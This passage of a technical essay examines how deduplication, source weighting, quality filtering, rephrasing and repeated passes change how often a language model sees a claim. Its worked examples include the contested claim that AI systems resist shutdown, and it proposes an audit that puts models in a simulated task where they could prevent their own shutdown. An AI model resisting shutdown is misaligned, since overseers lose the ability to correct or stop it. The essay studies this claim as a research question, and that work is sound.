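To find out why, Penedo and colleagues trained one model on the tenth of a 2013 snapshot that had survived deduplication across all snapshots, and another on text from the deleted nine-tenths, after removing copies within it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. This is probably because good pages tend to stay online, so later snapshots contained them too and the process deleted the 2013 copies. Junk that soon vanished from the web had no later copy to match, so it was kept.

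Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies. Removing copies from groups of fewer than about 100 may do harm. They also tried deleting repeated web addresses and repeated lines across all snapshots, and every version made the model worse.

Deduplicating within each snapshot also affects how often a claim appears in the training data, because the number of copies of a text then depends more on how long it stays online than on how many sites publish it. An article that 500 sites publish and take down a month later may appear only once, while a single page that stays online for ten years can appear in all 96 snapshots.

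### What current pipelines do

Developers now often remove nearly all copies and then put some repetition back on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such process. Exact hashing reduced 38.7 billion filtered web documents to 12.8 billion, and MinHash reduced those to 9.8 billion. Substring removal then deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, about 14% of the remaining text, while keeping at least one copy of each. For the MinHash step, the developers divided the corpus into 32 parts and searched each part separately, so up to 32 near-copies of an article could survive, one in each part.

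The Olmo 3 report acknowledges that the number of copies of a document is a weak sign of its quality, and that deduplication discards this information. The developers instead scored each document with a quality classifier and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

Other developers use the number of copies to decide how often to repeat a document. *K2-V2* kept one document from each group of near-copies and repeated it from 3 times for the smallest groups to 10 times for groups of more than 1,000. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, suggests repeat rates that rise with group size but have a cap for very large groups, which are often spam or standard text.

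### Whether copying is a sign of quality

Studies disagree about whether often-copied documents are good training data. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compared two ways of shrinking a web corpus called DCLM-baseline. Sampling documents at random, which keeps often-copied documents more common, produced a better model than removing all duplicates first. The paper concludes that documents with many copies in this corpus tend to be better.

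*FineWeb2* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 languages, compared how often its quality filters rejected documents with different numbers of copies. In French and most other languages checked, the filters rejected documents with no copies or very many copies more often than those in between. Models trained on documents grouped by number of copies showed a similar pattern. The developers therefore repeated documents from the best range up to 10 times, which improved benchmark scores.

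The two findings are compatible. A quality classifier had already filtered DCLM-baseline, probably removing much of the heavily copied spam. In K2-V2's data, groups of 1,000 or more near-copies were mostly disclaimers, terms and conditions and similar text. *FineWeb2* is most critical of repeating such documents, but they make up less than 0.01% of K2-V2's training mix.

However, these studies define quality by benchmark scores or by features such as formatting, so they don't show that much-copied pages are more accurate. Other sites may copy a clear, well-written article a few dozen times even if it contains a false claim. Repeating that article 10 times in the training data could help a model learn to write and also teach it the false claim.

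### When removing copies is the right correction

Lee and colleagues point out that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one copied the other or both quote the same source. Deleting a long duplicate passage therefore seldom removes an independent report. At most, it removes evidence that an editor thought the passage worth republishing, which is weaker evidence than an independent report.

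Deduplication treats hundreds of paraphrases of one article as separate sources, though different wording is poor evidence that they are independent. A document that copies only part of an article can also survive, as most of the state-coordinated Chinese text did in the corpus that Waight and colleagues studied. Substring removal would catch some of that text, but only where the copied passages were long enough.

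MinHash can also delete facts that appear nowhere else. Lee and colleagues found that many near-copies were computer-generated pages, identical except for names, dates or places. Most near-copies in Wikipedia, for example, were pages such as sports results. Each page may give a different result, but MinHash keeps one and deletes the rest.

A similar problem arises when a newspaper corrects an article. If the correction changes one word in 400, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.98, and MinHash will almost certainly treat them as copies. Deduplication then keeps only one version, and the rule for choosing it varies. Penedo and colleagues kept one at random, while the Olmo 3 developers kept the most recently crawled, which favours corrections. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes keeping whichever document the program reached first.

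### Two rival dates in one corpus

Suppose that 103 documents give the year in which a town finished its clock tower. Of these, 83 give 1887:

- 40 are exact copies of a 400-word news agency article.
- 25 are copies of the same article with about 60 words of the website's own text around it.
- 15 are longer pages that quote the article's paragraph about the date.
- 3 are independent records: a builder's letter, a diary and the council's minutes.

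The other 20 documents give 1889. They all retell one blog post, each in different words. The table shows how many passages give each year after each step, assuming each method catches everything it is meant to catch. The steps follow the order that the Olmo 3 developers used, except that the last row adds semantic deduplication, which they did not use.

| After this step | Passages for 1887 | Passages for 1889 | Share for 1887 |
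|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 83 | 20 | 81% |
| Exact hashing | 44 | 20 | 69% |
| MinHash | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Substring removal | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Semantic deduplication, at best | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Exact hashing reduces the 40 identical articles to one. The 25 copies with added text have a similarity of about 0.87 to the original, so MinHash removes them. The 15 longer pages share too little text with the article for MinHash to remove them, but substring removal deletes the paragraph they quote. None of these steps affects the 20 retellings.

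String-based deduplication would therefore move a model that matches frequencies from favouring 1887 to strongly favouring 1889. That is further from the evidence, which gives 1887 a probability of 98.5% under the assumptions of the bridge example, where each original source is right 80% of the time.

If the three independent records had given 1889 instead, the same steps would have helped by lowering the share for 1887 from 78% to 4%, close to the 1.5% that the evidence supports. The programs would have deleted the same text in both cases. Whether the correction is right depends on where the information in the remaining passages came from, which none of the methods checks.

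Semantic deduplication recovers the true number of sources in this example only if it groups all the retellings together and keeps the news article separate. If it groups the article with them, only one of the two years will survive from that group. The rules for K2-V2 would give a closer result, with 23 passages for 1887 and 20 for 1889. Its developers didn't describe removing substrings, and they would have repeated the news article five times because of the size of its group.

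### The effect on belief

No published study seems to have measured how deduplicating a corpus changes a model's confidence in the claims it contains. Developers usually judge deduplication by memorisation, prediction of new text and benchmark scores. For example, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, compared four methods by average benchmark score, which ranged from 47.8% to 49.2%. These scores don't show which claims gained or lost support.

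The closest evidence is an experiment in which Chang and colleagues added invented facts to pretraining data. The model at first learned more from exact copies than from paraphrases, even when questions reworded the fact or required combining several facts. The gain from copies faded faster, so the two gains were similar by the end. The researchers suggest that deduplication helps models partly because it slows this forgetting. However, the model was trained on copies and paraphrases equally often, whereas deduplication removes only the copies. The training data also contained no claims that competed with the invented facts.

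The Pythia models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could find claims whose passages in the Pile are mostly copies, then compare how much probability the two versions of each model assign to those claims and how easily contrary text overturns them. The extra half pass through the deduplicated corpus would complicate the comparison, because it also increases exposure to text that was never copied.

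New experiments would need large samples. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appeared 100 times. In a random sample of a billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, so the repetition would hardly affect a model trained on that sample.

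## Deciding how often a model sees a claim

Deduplication is one of several steps that change how often a model sees a claim. Developers also decide how much text to take from each source, which pages to drop, repeat or rewrite, and how many passes to make over the result. They usually choose these settings to raise benchmark scores, so they can change how often the model sees a claim without intending to.

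### One claim through the pipeline

If $n$ passages in a deduplicated pool assert a claim, the number the model sees in training is about

$$F = n \times w \times q \times g \times e$$

where $w$ is the weight of the source, $q$ is the average number of copies left after quality filtering, $g$ is the growth from rephrasing, and $e$ is the number of passes.

Source weights vary widely. *Olmo 3* reports that its developers cut web pages from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion (a factor of 0.55) and Wikipedia and Wikibooks from 3.69 billion to 2.51 billion (0.68), but increased web pages about mathematics from 34 billion to 152 billion (4.5). To choose the weights, they trained many models with 30 million parameters on different mixes, then estimated which mix would produce the model that best predicted the answers to benchmark questions. A source's accuracy affected its weight only if it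 helped with those answers. Within each web topic, they also set how often a page appears according to its quality score. In one example, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

People disagree about how far results from staged tests support the claim that AI systems will resist being shut down, which makes it a useful claim to trace. Suppose 1,000 well-edited explainers assert it and 1,000 forum threads dispute it. The developers give forums half weight. They include the best 20% of the explainers seven times, include 60% once and drop 20%, which doubles the total to 2,000 copies. They drop 40% of the threads. They then have a model rewrite each of the 800 remaining explainers in four styles, and make two passes over everything.

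| After this step | Explainers (for) | Forum threads (against) | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Source weights | × 1 = 1,000 | × 0.5 = 500 | 67% |
| Quality curve | × 2 = 2,000 | × 0.6 = 300 | 87% |
| Rephrasing | × 2.6 = 5,200 | × 1 = 300 | 95% |
| Two passes | × 2 = 10,400 | × 2 = 600 | 95% |

The claim's share rose from 50% to 95%, although nobody had assessed the claim or found new evidence for it. The second pass did not change the claim's share or its density in the training text, because that pass doubled everything else too.

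### What repeated passes are worth

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for the value of repeated passes. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* explains, it converts $U$ distinct tokens and $R$ extra passes into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left(1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right)$$

The constant $R^*$ comes from fitting the formula to training runs. If $R^*$ is 15, three extra passes are worth 2.7 passes over fresh text, 39 are worth 13.9, and no number of extra passes can be worth more than 15. In the study, up to about four passes did almost no harm. Gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at about 40.

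Later experiments found that extra passes can be harmful, whereas in this formula they are at worst useless. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss began to rise when a text was repeated too many times. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with fresh text in models with 23 million to 361 million weights. A token in a second pass was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes in runs of 300 tokens per weight. In about a quarter of the available comparisons, the repeated run had a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

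The best number of passes also depends on the size of the corpus. When Chai and Xiong kept the corpus fixed, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the corpus grew with the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) likewise found, in theory and in experiments, that developers can repeat a larger corpus more times before the benefit runs out.

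Developers can repeat a small source more often if they mix it with plenty of fresh text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures and found that the best number of repeats reached 15 to 20. That number is

$$r = \frac{h \times D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{source}}}$$

where $h$ is the source's share of the training text. A source of 1 billion tokens that fills 2% of a trillion-token run therefore appears 20 times. But loosening a quality filter often worked better than repeating the few pages that passed a strict one. After 30 billion tokens, loss was 2.33 with pages from roughly the top tenth and 2.80 with the top hundredth. A looser filter probably also admits more authors, which would make the surviving reports of a claim more independent.

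All these studies measured how well models predict text, not which claims they treat as settled. Limiting each page to seven or 20 repeats can keep the loss low, but a claim can still dominate if it appears on thousands of different pages.

### Rephrased pages

Rephrasing, now a standard part of preparing training data, adds passages that string-based deduplication would not recognise as copies. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, note that the chipmaker NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens for its web corpus Nemotron-CC. Niklaus and colleagues compared rephrasing methods by training models on equal amounts of rewritten and original text. Models trained with pages rewritten as mathematics problems, tables, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials averaged 14.3 to 15.3 on benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary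 web corpus and 13.1 for Wikipedia-style paraphrases. A rewriting model with a billion weights was good enough, so rephrasing takes little compute. They used these findings to build a public dataset of 486 billion rephrased tokens.

Rewriting can turn one page into several new passages. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes rewriting each document in four styles, as in the shutdown example. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used two kinds of rewrite, one in clear prose like Wikipedia's and one in conversational questions and answers.

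Rewriting can help either side of a dispute, depending on which pages developers choose. The developers of a German-language model used a model to rewrite 84 billion tokens of pages they had judged educationally poor as textbook passages, children's textbook passages or blog posts (*From Data to Device*, 2026). Models trained on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with. If the developers in the shutdown example had rewritten only the pages their quality filter dropped, once each, the data would contain 2,200 passages for the claim and 500 against before the second pass. The claim's share would be 81% instead of 95%.

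Rewriting would also put the forum users' opinions in a textbook's style. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model preferred claims in formal text, so rewriting might make a model more likely to accept a claim, as well as making the claim more frequent. *Olmo 3* describes a similar change of form, in which its developers used GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. A commenter's opinion can become the answer marked correct in these questions, which made up 5.9% of the midtraining mix.

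### Who decides

The people who build a quality classifier influence which claims a model sees most. *Olmo 3* trained its classifier to prefer text that resembles chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A page about AI in that style would probably score well even if it were wrong. The choice of benchmarks also affects the data. *Olmo 3* got different mixes when it emphasised general questions, mathematics or coding.

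Other teams inherit these choices. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nemotron data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from South Korea's SK Telecom, names Nemotron-CC as a main source of its English web text. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes 5 billion tokens of Nemotron questions and answers. Agreement among these models is weak evidence for a claim, because they share some of their training data.

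### Five ways to treat an over-repeated claim

Suppose a team finds that its training mix has 5,200 passages for the shutdown claim and 300 against it, while the independent evidence is about evenly split.

The team could delete passages before the model learns the claim, which avoids the difficulty of erasing a frequent fact later. But to make the sides equal, it would have to delete 4,900 passages, along with whatever else those pages contain. Broad filters, such as the one Tice and colleagues used on text about AI, remove more of this other content. The deletion has failed if the model still asserts the claim in wordings the search missed, or can't explain the claim when a user raises it.

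A cap on repetition keeps every page. Developers already cap whole sources, and *Olmix* (2026) writes the rule as

$$p \le \frac{kN}{D}$$

where $p$ is a source's share of the run, $N$ is its number of tokens, $D$ is the length of the run and $k$ is the most repeats allowed. With $k = 4$, a source of 10 billion tokens can fill at most 4% of a trillion-token run. In tests, *Olmix* could apply this limit while choosing the mix without losing performance. The team could similarly allow one copy of each page about shutdown and no rewrites, which would leave 800 passages for and 300 against, a share of 73%. It would give up some of the benefit of repeating and rewriting good pages. A cap on every claim would also weaken those that have many independent sources. To catch this, the team should check whether the model has become less sure of well-supported facts, such as the capitals of small countries.

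A team can add accurate text without removing any data, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that added text can change a model's answers. For a contested claim, the added text would describe the evidence and the disagreement rather than assert the opposite. The main drawback is that 4,900 passages generated from one set of instructions amount to a single source, so the team would be offsetting one distortion with another. If the approach failed, the added text might change answers to similar questions but have no consistent effect elsewhere, as in OpenAI's results.

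Labelling text with its source and date doesn't change how often the model sees a claim, but it gives the model a way to discount unreliable or outdated text. With a date attached, "chatbots can't search the web" becomes a statement about a particular year. Every step of the pipeline would have to preserve the labels, though, and any program that rewrites pages would have to copy the author and date to the new version. The evidence that models learn to trust reliable labels comes from small, artificial experiments. If labelling fails, the model will answer carefully only when the prompt includes a label, and will otherwise be as overconfident as before.

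The easiest option is to leave the data alone and correct the model in post-training. Developers can revise the correction without repeating pretraining, and many of a model's answers about itself already come from post-training. But what the model learned in pretraining may survive the correction, as Nutter and colleagues' implanted claims did. Developers can check by removing the chat formatting or fine-tuning the model on unrelated text, then seeing whether the old answer returns.

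For a contested claim, a cap on repetition is the best first step. It undoes repetition that the developers added themselves, and it doesn't require them to decide which side is right. If the claim's share of the data is still far out of proportion to the evidence, they can add text that describes the dispute. Deletion makes more sense for spam, and post-training makes more sense for facts about the assistant, such as its name.

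### Ignorance and control

One objection to filtering is that it leaves a model without information about a subject it needs to reason about. A model trained on no text about AI systems resisting shutdown can't do much to help a researcher test for that behaviour or a legislator regulate it. It could also be harder to train safely, because if a flawed training task rewarded it for avoiding shutdown, nothing in its earlier data would have described that behaviour as a mistake.

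This is a good argument against deleting a whole subject, but it is much weaker against a cap. Chang and colleagues' estimates imply a rough minimum of 150 passages for a long run, and the cap in the example leaves 800. Developers can also keep the existing text and add to it. In Tice and colleagues' tests of base models, adding aligned documents to the full corpus reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did. Supplying documents in the prompt also helps, although a model with no background in the subject may judge them badly.

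Another objection is that weighting claims lets developers choose a model's opinions. A company could play down its own failures, or a government could demand more weight for its own account of events. Users would have no way to tell that this had happened, because they would see only the model's answers.

Developers can reply that they already influence those opinions, as the shutdown example shows, and that no neutral setting exists. Training on the web as it stands favours whoever publishes and copies the most. Some weighting is therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't justify adjusting the frequency of individual claims to suit the developer.

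A better safeguard is to choose a general rule, such as counting each independent source once, before knowing which claims it will favour, and to apply it to every subject. Developers should also publish the rule and the resulting counts. Outsiders can check the counts if the corpus is open, like Olmo 3's, but not if its sources are only partly public, as *Motif 3* acknowledges its own are. Someone who dislikes a claim could still bias the count by treating its separate sources as one, so people on both sides of the dispute should trace the sources independently and compare their results.

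### An audit of the shutdown claim

A data team could test whether repetition has made a model too sure that AI systems will resist being shut down. The team first needs to define the claim precisely. Here the claim is a prediction, "advanced AI systems will resist shutdown by default", so a passage that only reports a test result, such as "some models interfered with shutdown in a test", doesn't count as asserting it.

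#### Counting passages and sources

Public tools such as infini-gram and WIMBD can search large open corpora for strings of words. Gottesman and colleagues' index finds people, places and things more reliably than string searches do, and it shows at which training step a model saw each passage. But it covers only Wikipedia and finds text by Wikidata entry, so it suits claims about named entities better than predictions about AI. For those predictions, the team should search for phrases such as "switch off" and "shut down" near words for AI, then read a random sample of the results.

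Suppose the search returns 200,000 passages from a six-trillion-token training mix. In a sample of 1,000, 120 assert the prediction, 30 dispute it, and 850 do neither, including passages from novels and advice on restarting a computer. The team would estimate 24,000 passages asserting the prediction and 6,000 disputing it, with margins of error of about 4,000 and 2,000. The team should search the final mix, including repeats and rewrites, because a count from the original pool would miss the effects of weighting.

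Next, the team traces each sampled passage to its origin, such as an experiment, an essay or an interview. Kazdan and colleagues use a formula for the effective number of distinct meanings in a corpus that works equally well for origins:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of passages that go back to origin $i$. If half of the passages supporting the claim retell one experiment, a quarter repeat one essay, and ten other origins account for 2.5% each, the effective number is 3.1. If the passages against the claim come in equal shares from eight origins, their effective number is 8. The claim would have 80% of the passages but fewer effective sources than the opposing view. This number measures only how concentrated the sources are, so the team still has to judge how strong each one is.

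#### Training small models

To find out whether repetition causes the model's confidence, the team trains small models that differ only in how often they see the claim. A model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the largest size the Olmo 3 developers used for such experiments, would be suitable. This is a sixtieth of the full run, so the same density means 400 passages for the claim and 100 against. The team keeps the 100 fixed and varies the rest:

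| Passages for | Passages against | Share for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 1,600 | 100 | 94% |

Each page should also appear as many times as it would in the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies differences in repetition as a reason small experiments give the wrong mix for large models. If the full run shows each page four times, the version with 400 passages should use 100 pages four times each, rather than 400 pages once. The team needs at least three runs of each version, because a model's answers can swing between checkpoints. The team should also add an invented fact at the same density as the claim. If the model can't recall that fact, the claim may be too rare for a model of this size to learn.

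Another version could keep 400 passages but draw them evenly from all 12 sources. If its results match those of the ordinary 400-passage version, the model is responding to the number of passages rather than the number of sources.

For a quicker first look, the team could run what the Olmo 3 developers call a microanneal: training an existing model further on about 10 billion tokens, half of them from the data under test. The existing model has probably already seen the claim, though, and text added late in training can have an unusually large effect.

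#### Testing whether the claim is settled

The team then applies the four tests to every version:

- **Recall:** Ask what AI systems will do when someone tries to shut them down, in several wordings and formats, and count how often the model asserts the prediction.
- **Confidence:** Measure the probability of "yes" and "no" after a direct question. A model that matches frequencies would give the claim 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94 in the last three versions.
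- **Contrary text:** Add a report of AI systems that accepted shutdown, and in a separate prompt a report of systems that resisted. Check whether the model's answer changes by a similar amount in each direction.
- **Further training:** Train one copy on text for the claim and another on text against it, and compare how much each needs before its answer changes.

A disputed prediction shouldn't pass all four tests for a settled claim. A good model would describe the disagreement, give neither side a probability near 1, and respond to good evidence for either. Since a model's actions can differ from its answers, the team should also put each model in a simulated task where it can prevent its own shutdown.

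If confidence rises with the number of passages while the sources stay the same, repetition is raising the model's confidence beyond what the evidence warrants, and the team should cap how often the claim appears. If confidence is the same in every version that includes passages for the claim, a cap is unlikely to help. The team should then run the recall and confidence tests on the full-size base model and its post-trained version to see whether the answer comes from post-training.
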